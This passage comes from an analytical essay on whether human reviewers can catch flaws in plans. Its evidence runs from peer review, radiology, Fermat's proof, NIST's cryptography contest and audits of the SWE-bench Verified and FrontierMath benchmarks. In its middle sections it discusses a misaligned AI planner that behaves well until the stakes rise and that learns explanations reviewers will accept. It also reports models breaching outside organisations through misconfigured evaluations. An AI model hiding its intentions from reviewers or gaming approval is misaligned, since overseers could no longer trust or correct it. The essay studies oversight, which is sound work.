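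The feedback brought no detectable benefit, but these trials could easily have missed a small one. Only 35 reviewers in the first trial and 95 in the second had enough data to analyse. The comparison groups also saw the other reviewers' reports and the editor's decision letter, which are a form of feedback. More importantly, the researchers measured editors' opinions of the reviews rather than the number of errors found, and editors can't tell reviewers about errors they missed themselves.

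Experience doesn't seem to make up for this. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. According to the overview *Peer Review*, the study identified no type of formal training or experience that predicted how well someone reviewed. Kahneman and Klein would expect this of people who have had a lot of practice but little clear feedback on whether they were right.

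### Practice cases with immediate answers

Radiologists can get much better feedback from test sets. *Radiologist Self-training* (Lewis, Borecky and colleagues, 2022) describes an Australian programme called BREAST, whose sets each contain 60 mammograms, 20 of them with cancer. A radiologist spends about two hours on a set, marking where she thinks each cancer is. She then sees her scores, how they compare with other people's, and the true location of every cancer.

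Screening readers in New South Wales typically read about 3,800 mammograms a year and find roughly 55 cancers per 10,000, or about 21 cancers a year. With a test set, they see nearly as many cancers in one sitting and learn immediately which ones they missed.

*Look how far we have come* reports that radiologists who used the sets regularly became 20% to 31% better at locating cancers in them. Some of that improvement may come from getting used to the test. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, Trieu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) gave 25 radiologists in Vietnam a set made up mainly of star-shaped masses, a type of cancer that radiologists there often missed. After seeing the answers, they read a second set with a wider mix of cancers. The share of star-shaped masses they found rose by 20.6% in relative terms, and they took no longer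 to read the set.

They also became more likely to flag healthy women. The share of healthy cases they correctly passed fell by 18.5%, and a measure of how well they separated cancers from healthy cases across all thresholds fell by 5.4%. Part of the rise in detection may therefore come from a greater willingness to flag cases. But they also got better at marking where the cancer was, which is harder to achieve just by flagging more cases. The second set was more difficult and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the feedback contributed.

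What reviewers learn probably depends on which cases they practise on. British breast screening organisers were worried about a rise in false recalls, so they produced a set of practice cases focused on features that do not need further tests. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*, compared 317 readers' results on ordinary sets before and after this one and reported a significantly lower recall rate afterwards. An institution that shows its reviewers only their false approvals might need to show them some of their false alarms too.

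### Whether the practice carries over to the clinic

For patients, the important question is whether radiologists find more cancers at work. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) followed 41 readers in New South Wales for the two years before and the two years after the year of their first test set. The median number of cancers found rose from 55.2 to 61.6 per 10,000 mammograms, but the increase just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

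The rate rose for 28 of the readers and fell for 13. Those who improved had started with lower rates, and Qenam and colleagues suggest that these readers had more room to improve. Chance could produce the same pattern. A typical reader would have found about 42 cancers in two years, and chance alone would often shift that number by six or seven, about 15%. Even if readers learned nothing from the test, the rates of those who had been unlucky before it would tend to rise afterwards, and the rates of those who had been lucky would tend to fall.

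Better evidence comes from an earlier study by the same team, which compared radiologists who had used test sets with colleagues who never had. Among those who read at least 2,000 mammograms a year, users improved relative to non-users. But the study didn't assign radiologists to the groups at random, and those who choose to practise may already be keener to improve. One member of the team sits on the board of a company that provides this kind of training.

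Test scores are at least somewhat related to performance at work. Chen, James and colleagues found in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* that among 447 British readers, those who detected many cancers at work had significantly higher test scores than those who had low detection rates and raised many false alarms. But the link seems weak. They sorted readers into four groups by performance at work, and their statistics imply that these groups account for only about 4% of the variation in test scores.

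On this evidence, prompt and specific feedback probably helps radiologists find more cancers at work, but the size of the gain is unclear. The case for such feedback is still stronger than the case for giving peer reviewers general advice.

### Planting flaws in ordinary work

An institution can also build feedback into the job. At airports, software inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags, then shows screeners whether they caught the threat. An institution that reviews plans could slip in some with known flaws, tell reviewers which flaws they missed, and withdraw those plans before anyone acts on them.

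Planting flaws could help by making them less rare, which should weaken the prevalence effect, and by giving reviewers quick, clear feedback. Evans and colleagues' study casts doubt on the first benefit, because their planted cancers roughly tripled the prevalence and radiologists still missed 30% of them. An institution might have to plant many more flaws to make its reviewers as alert as people in a test.

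The study didn't test the second benefit, because radiologists never heard about the planted cancers they missed. The studies of test sets didn't measure the effect of feedback during ordinary work. They make it plausible, but don't establish, that planted flaws would help reviewers catch real ones.

An institution would also need many planted flaws to tell whether its programme was working. Suppose it wanted to confirm that its detection rate had risen from 70% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, it would need about 290 planted flaws before the change and another 290 after it. A software company could plant that many, but a government that reviews a few large plans a year could not.

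The main limitation is that the institution can plant only the kinds of flaw it knows how to make. The organisers of the Vietnamese study already knew which cancers radiologists were missing and could choose examples from an archive, but no such archive exists for the subtle errors in a superhuman planner's proposals. Practice on familiar errors could also do harm if reviewers treated them as a complete list. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, a warning about security problems drew people's attention away from the other bug.

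Plans from completed projects could widen the range of mistakes reviewers learn from, because they would contain mistakes that nobody had thought to plant. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents, and people who work with them, on research problems whose solutions appeared too recently for the agents to have learned them. An institution could similarly give its reviewers old plans without saying how they turned out. Reviewers might recognise a famous failure, though, and a superhuman planner's mistakes may not resemble human ones.

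### Mistakes that leave no chance to learn

An institution can learn from a false approval only if it survives the mistake and can still change course. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these conditions may not hold for the most important decisions about AI. Like Carlsmith, they credit much of science's progress to testing ideas and revising the ones that fail. AI safety researchers lack a safe way to do this. If they wrongly conclude that a system is safe, its developer may release a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals nobody intended, which could cause a catastrophe before anyone notices the error.

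Their argument about releasing a system also applies to approving plans. If an institution approves a plan from a misaligned AI, the plan may do its harm before reviewers can notice the mistake and learn from it.

People can learn from reviewing weaker systems, but they may learn the wrong lessons. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models often reveal misaligned intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. A reviewer who learns to look for these signs would be badly prepared for a system that shows neither.

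A long run of successes would also be weaker evidence than it looks. If 100 approved plans turn out well, the failure rate for similar plans is probably below 3%. But a misaligned planner might have reason to behave well until the stakes were high enough. Reviewers would then trust it more after each success, even though those successes wouldn't show how it would behave when the stakes were higher.

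Bowkis and colleagues' argument applies only to mistakes whose first visible sign is severe and irreversible harm. Drexler's small steps could leave fewer mistakes of that kind, because dividing one distant outcome into several nearer ones restores some feedback. Reviewers could write down what they expect from each stage and compare it with what happens. If a flaw had a 20% chance of becoming visible at each stage of a ten-stage plan, reviewers would have an 87% chance of seeing it before the last stage began.

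Bowkis and colleagues examine a research programme that is also incremental, since each AI system is meant to be only slightly more capable than the last. They warn that methods which work on weaker models may still fail on models more capable than people.

Reviewers who see a plan in small steps may also misjudge their own ability. Kahneman thinks financiers and intelligence analysts become overconfident partly because they get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements and very little on their long-term ones. Reviewers who had correctly approved nine stages of a plan would have good reason to trust their judgement of the next stage, but little evidence that they could tell what the whole plan would lead to.

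## What well-resourced institutions have caught and missed

Most of the studies so far tested one resource at a time, or examined reviews that lacked at least one. Some institutions have had plenty of time, several experts and good tools together. No experiment measures what share of flaws they catch, but a few well-documented cases show which flaws they missed and how people eventually found them.

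### Checking a proof line by line

On 23 June 1993 the mathematician Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians had sought a proof for over 350 years. According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke*, Wiles submitted a 200-page manuscript to a prestigious journal, whose editor divided it among six reviewers.

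Nick Katz, one of the referees for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, spent two months checking every logical step of his section with a colleague, Luc Illusie. Even if their section was half the manuscript, they averaged fewer than two pages a day. When they couldn't follow a step, Katz emailed Wiles, who sent a fix. In late August one of his answers didn't satisfy them, and when Wiles looked more closely, he saw that the proof had a gap. He needed about a year to repair it, with help from his former student Richard Taylor.

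Wiles had already taken Katz through much of the argument in a course of lectures at Princeton early in 1993, and Katz had noticed nothing wrong. He found the gap only when he had to account for every line and could keep asking questions until he understood each one. This supports the view that changing how someone checks can matter more than having them check again.

It also helped that Katz didn't have to show that the step was false. In mathematics, a step that competent readers can't follow counts against a proof until the author explains it. A patent examiner, by contrast, has to state grounds for refusing an application. An institution could apply the mathematicians' rule to plans and reject any that the planner couldn't explain to the reviewers' satisfaction.

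The rule works less well if the author is good at satisfying reviewers with wrong explanations. Wiles wanted to know whether his proof was correct, and he confirmed the gap himself. A planner trained on human approval might instead have learned which explanations reviewers accept. The rule also depends on reviewers being able to follow every step once someone explains it, and on the review being short enough to finish, whereas the referees of the Kepler proof gave up after about four years.

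### A public contest to break encryption

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a much larger review. A powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, so in 2016 NIST asked cryptographers to submit methods that would resist one. At the end of 2017 it published 69 submissions, with their specifications and code, and invited anyone to attack them.

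Researchers broke several submissions to NIST's post-quantum cryptography standardization process within weeks. They could often prove a break with a short program that recovered a secret key or forged a signature. Such proof avoids the problem many institutions have of working out which of their reviewers' objections are correct. By early 2019 NIST had cut the field to 26 candidates, which are listed in *Status Report on the First Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Alperin-Sheriff and colleagues, 2019).

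The contest had much of what Drexler asks for, including rival proposals, independent critics and approval in stages. The critics had good reasons to try hard, since breaking a well-known design makes a cryptographer's reputation and many of them had entered rival designs.

One of the 26 survivors was SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. It survived two more rounds, and in July 2022 NIST's *Third Round Status Report* moved it to a fourth as one of four alternates that could still become standards. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor.

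A user's secret in SIKE is a route through a vast network of mathematical objects called elliptic curves. To let the other computer work out the same key, the user also has to publish where the route sends certain points. Castryck and Decru found a way to use those points to guess the route a little at a time and check each guess before going on. Searching for the whole route at once would have taken an attacker far too long.

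Cryptographers had already studied these points. In 2017 one of them used the same kind of information to break some altered versions of the method, though not the version in the contest. The theorem behind the new attack had been available since 1997. Specialists had nearly five years to find the flaw during the contest, and more than a decade in total after the underlying design was published.

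Sceptics can fairly call this a shared blind spot among well-resourced experts. More readers with the same background would probably not have helped, because the attack came from a branch of mathematics that few of the people studying SIKE used. But optimists can point out that a new method did find the flaw, and that the open contest helped. NIST would not have known which specialist to hire, but publishing everything let people with unusual knowledge come forward. A government could do the same with an economic plan if the plan were not secret.

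NIST also limited the damage by moving slowly. It had not approved SIKE and had already chosen a different method as its main standard for the same purpose. Rainbow, a digital signature method, had come closer to approval. It was a third-round finalist in February 2022, when Ward Beullens showed that an ordinary laptop could break its smallest version in a weekend. In both cases, reviewers had missed a fatal flaw for years, but NIST still had time to drop the design.

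It was partly luck that the attacks came before a decision. Nothing about the contest prevented them from coming five years after it. NIST could wait because quantum computers powerful enough to break current encryption did not yet exist. An institution under pressure to act on a plan might not have years to wait.

### Test sets that experts had approved

Later audits of two AI benchmarks give a better idea of how many flaws a careful review misses.

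The first is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Each problem gives a model a description of a fault in real software, and hidden tests then check whether the model has fixed it. A problem is unfair if the tests require something the description leaves out, because a correct fix can then fail.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company tried to remove faulty problems from an older collection. It had 93 developers screen 1,699 problems. The developers had to pass a qualifying test, received detailed feedback during training, and had time to get to know the software. Three of them separately rated each problem on whether its description was too vague and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a problem if even one of the three reported a serious fault. The screening removed 68.3% of the problems.

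OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
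| Tests insist on details of the solution that a correct fix need not share | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for behaviour that the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a model could fix the fault correctly and still fail for using another name. In another problem, the description covered one fault but the tests covered three.

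OpenAI picked these 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Models fail unfair problems more often than fair ones, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole set. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4% of all 500 were faulty.

The true share could be higher. A model can pass an unfair test if the official solution was in its training data, and OpenAI found that every leading model it examined had been trained on at least some of the problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If OpenAI had chosen problems that GPT-5.2 failed, it might have left some of those 31 out of the audit. Looking at failures also reveals little about which tests are too lenient, because models pass those.

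Even so, the original screening seems to have caught most of the faulty problems. The developers removed about 1,160 problems and passed about 539. If 16.4% of the 539 were faulty, about 88 faulty problems got through. If every removal was justified, the screening caught about 93% of the faulty problems. OpenAI accepts that its rule probably removed some good problems. If half of the removals were mistakes, the screening caught about 87%. Both figures are probably too high, since the audit did not cover every problem.

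A review can therefore catch roughly nine in ten faulty items and still approve a set in which one in six is faulty, if most of the items it received were faulty. An institution needs to know both its detection rate and what share of the plans it receives are flawed to judge how far to trust the plans it approves.

The prevalence effect can't easily explain these misses, because faults were very common in the older collection. The developers were also looking for this kind of fault. A developer may have noticed the problem but rated it as minor, which would have kept it in the set. Shen and colleagues' AI reviewers similarly described a flaw and approved the patch anyway.

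The second collection is FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems published by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12.

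AI models helped to reveal the errors. Epoch had already found faults in two problems while testing several versions of GPT-5.2, so some of the models deserved credit they had not received (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). In May 2026, Epoch announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and planned a thorough human review before releasing corrected scores. The final share was higher, so the later work must have found more errors or counted some that the first pass had not considered fatal.

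Epoch AI called the errors "small but critical" in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Models scored higher on the corrected set, though their ranking stayed similar. The higher scores suggest that the old answer key had marked some correct answers wrong.

The 42% is the share of approved problems that had errors, which is different from the false approval rate. To calculate that rate, we would also need to know how many flawed problems the reviewers caught before release. If they caught another 147, they approved half of the flawed problems, and if they caught another 441, they approved a quarter.

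Both audits weaken the optimists' argument based on how experiments establish ground truth. Slow, collective work settled the answers to Pang and colleagues' reading questions well, but groups of qualified people approved many faulty questions on harder material.

### What exposed the flaws

How people eventually found each flaw gives some idea of whether a longer or larger review could have caught it earlier.

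| Case | Time until people found the flaw | How they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Wiles's proof | About two months from the announcement | Line-by-line reading, with questions to the author |
| SIKE | Nearly five years from entering the contest | An attack using mathematics from a neighbouring field |
| SWE-bench Verified | Up to 18 months from release | An AI model's repeated failures, then review by engineers |
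| FrontierMath | About 18 months from release for the oldest problems | AI-assisted review, then human review |

Katz needed only time, skill and a willing author, while breaking SIKE took a new idea. The errors in the two test sets fall between these cases, because people could recognise them once a model had shown them where to look. Anyone can see, for example, that a description leaves out the name of a function. The developers in 2024 could judge such faults, but they had to find them among thousands of lines of code and text.

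That favours the optimists, at least for work that people can understand. If reviewers fail mainly at searching, an institution can help them catch many more errors by pointing them to suspicious places. It can find such places with little effort by looking for problems that an AI model repeatedly fails or answers differently from the key. For a superhuman planner's proposal, the institution would need a similar sign of trouble. Disagreement among several planners about a forecast could be one, but they could also all agree and be wrong.

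When a flaw escapes every review, it also matters how soon someone notices the consequences. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations dating back to April had let its models breach three outside organisations. The disclosure came up to about four months after the first of these evaluations. The company may have spent part of that time investigating, so it could have detected the problem sooner. But even a few weeks would be too long if a plan could do irreversible harm in its first days.

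### The missing denominator

We cannot work out how well institutions do by counting the catches and misses in cases like these. A detection rate requires the total number of flaws, which nobody knows because we can count a miss only after somebody has found it.

Suppose an institution catches 80 of the 100 flaws in the plans it reviews. Of the 20 it misses, half come to light in the first five years, half of the remainder in the next five, and so on. After one year, people know of about 3 misses, and the detection rate appears to be 97%. After five years, they know of 10, and the rate appears to be 89%. After ten years, it appears to be 84%, still above the true 80%. The reviewers seem to get worse over time, although their work hasn't changed.

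Counts of what reviewers missed can be too low for decades, because they leave out flaws that nobody has found yet. An AI model found a flaw in OpenBSD that had been there for 27 years, and no count could have included it before then. Recent reviews will look better than old ones because there has been less time to find what they missed, which makes it hard to tell whether an institution has improved.

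Publicity distorts the count in the other direction. Referees often find gaps in proofs, and the authors usually fix them before anyone else hears about them. The gap in Wiles's proof became famous because he had already announced the result. Outsiders rarely learn of the bad plans an institution turned down, while a serious miss may lead to an inquiry. The cases in this section are very weak evidence of how often institutions fail, because people wrote about them for being unusual.

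An audit of everything an institution approved is a better guide to what it missed than a list of known failures. Epoch's revision covered its whole collection, while OpenAI concentrated its audit on problems where it expected trouble. But auditors miss errors too, so even a complete audit gives only a minimum count of what the institution missed.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and later catching a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, they conclude that they had marked about half of the fish in the lake. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, since at least the early 1990s to estimate how many faults an inspection has missed.

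Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws in a plan and another, working separately, finds 15. Ten flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer has found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, or half. If she also found half of all the flaws in the plan, and she found 15, there must be 30 in total. The general formula is:

estimated total = (flaws found by the first × flaws found by the second) / flaws found by both

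The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 flaws. Together the reviewers found 25 different flaws (20 + 15 − 10), so an estimated 5 remain. With numbers this small, the total could easily be off by six or seven even if every assumption holds, so the number of flaws left might be anywhere from none to about a dozen.

The method is attractive because it needs no answer key or planted flaws. An institution only has to have its reviewers work independently and compare their lists, after removing false alarms and deciding which reports describe the same flaw.

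The formula also assumes that the flaws the first reviewer found were no easier for the second to find than the others were. This is false if the reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose the plan had 50 flaws, 20 of which neither reviewer could have found. The two lists could still have 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common. The formula would then give the same total of 30, because it estimates only the flaws that the reviewers had some chance of finding. The institution would believe that 5 flaws remained when there were 25.

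If some flaws are harder to find than others, the estimate is too low even for flaws that both reviewers could find. Both reviewers tend to find the easy ones, so their lists overlap more, and a large overlap makes it look as if they have found nearly everything. The sceptics' mixture of 50 easy flaws, 30 hard ones and 20 impossible ones shows how large the error can be.

| Two reviewers, 100 flaws | All flaws equally hard | Sceptics' mixture |
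|---|---|---|
| Found by each reviewer | 32 | 32 |
| Found by both | 10 | 18 |
| Different flaws found | 53 | 45 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 55 |
| Estimated to remain | 47 | 10 |
| Actually remaining | 47 | 55 |

When all flaws are equally hard, the estimate is right on average. In the mixture the reviewers find fewer flaws, yet the formula suggests that they have nearly finished. The size of the error depends on the variance in how hard the flaws are to find. If *m* is the average chance of finding a flaw and *V* is the variance of those chances, the formula gives roughly this share of the true total:

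*m*² / (*m*² + *V*)

In the mixture, *m* is 0.315 and *V* is 0.0815, so the share is 55%.

Adding reviewers helps only a little. The statistician Anne Chao's refined version of the method compares the number of flaws that exactly one reviewer found with the number that exactly two found. If many flaws have only one finder, many others probably have none. Five reviewers of the mixture would find about 56 flaws, and Chao's formula would put the total at about 60. She designed the formula to give a lower bound, so the 60 should be read as a minimum.

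Reviewers with different skills cause the opposite error. This same formula produced the estimate of about 150,000 vulnerabilities in OpenMRS, where two methods found only one in common. A financial expert and an engineer might find no flaws in common, in which case the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. The same would have happened in many of the Lucent inspections, where reviewers' lists seldom overlapped.

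An institution can still learn from the comparison if it uses people with similar skills and treats the estimate as a minimum. An estimate of 30 remaining flaws shows that the plan is not ready, but an estimate of zero could mean either that the reviewers found everything or that they all missed the same things.

The method cannot help when no reviewer finds a flaw. Before July 2022, no team had found a fatal flaw in the version of SIKE under review, so there were no lists to compare. An institution would be in the same position if all its reviewers approved a superhuman planner's proposal without finding a flaw.
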